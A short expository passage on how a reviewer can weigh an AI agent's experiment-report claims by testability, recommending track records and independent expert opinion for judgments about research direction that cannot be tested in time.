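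A reviewer can apply the same distinctions to an ordinary experiment report. "B scores higher on clean test data" has a definite test, so the reviewer can rely on the result if the test is sound. "Data order helps because the model learns easy examples first" needs experiments that could prove it wrong. "This line of research is worth another six months" has no test that will give an answer in time. Here the agent's record on similar past decisions is useful, if the team has kept one, and the reviewer should also ask someone who knows the field and hasn't read the agent's argument to assess the question.
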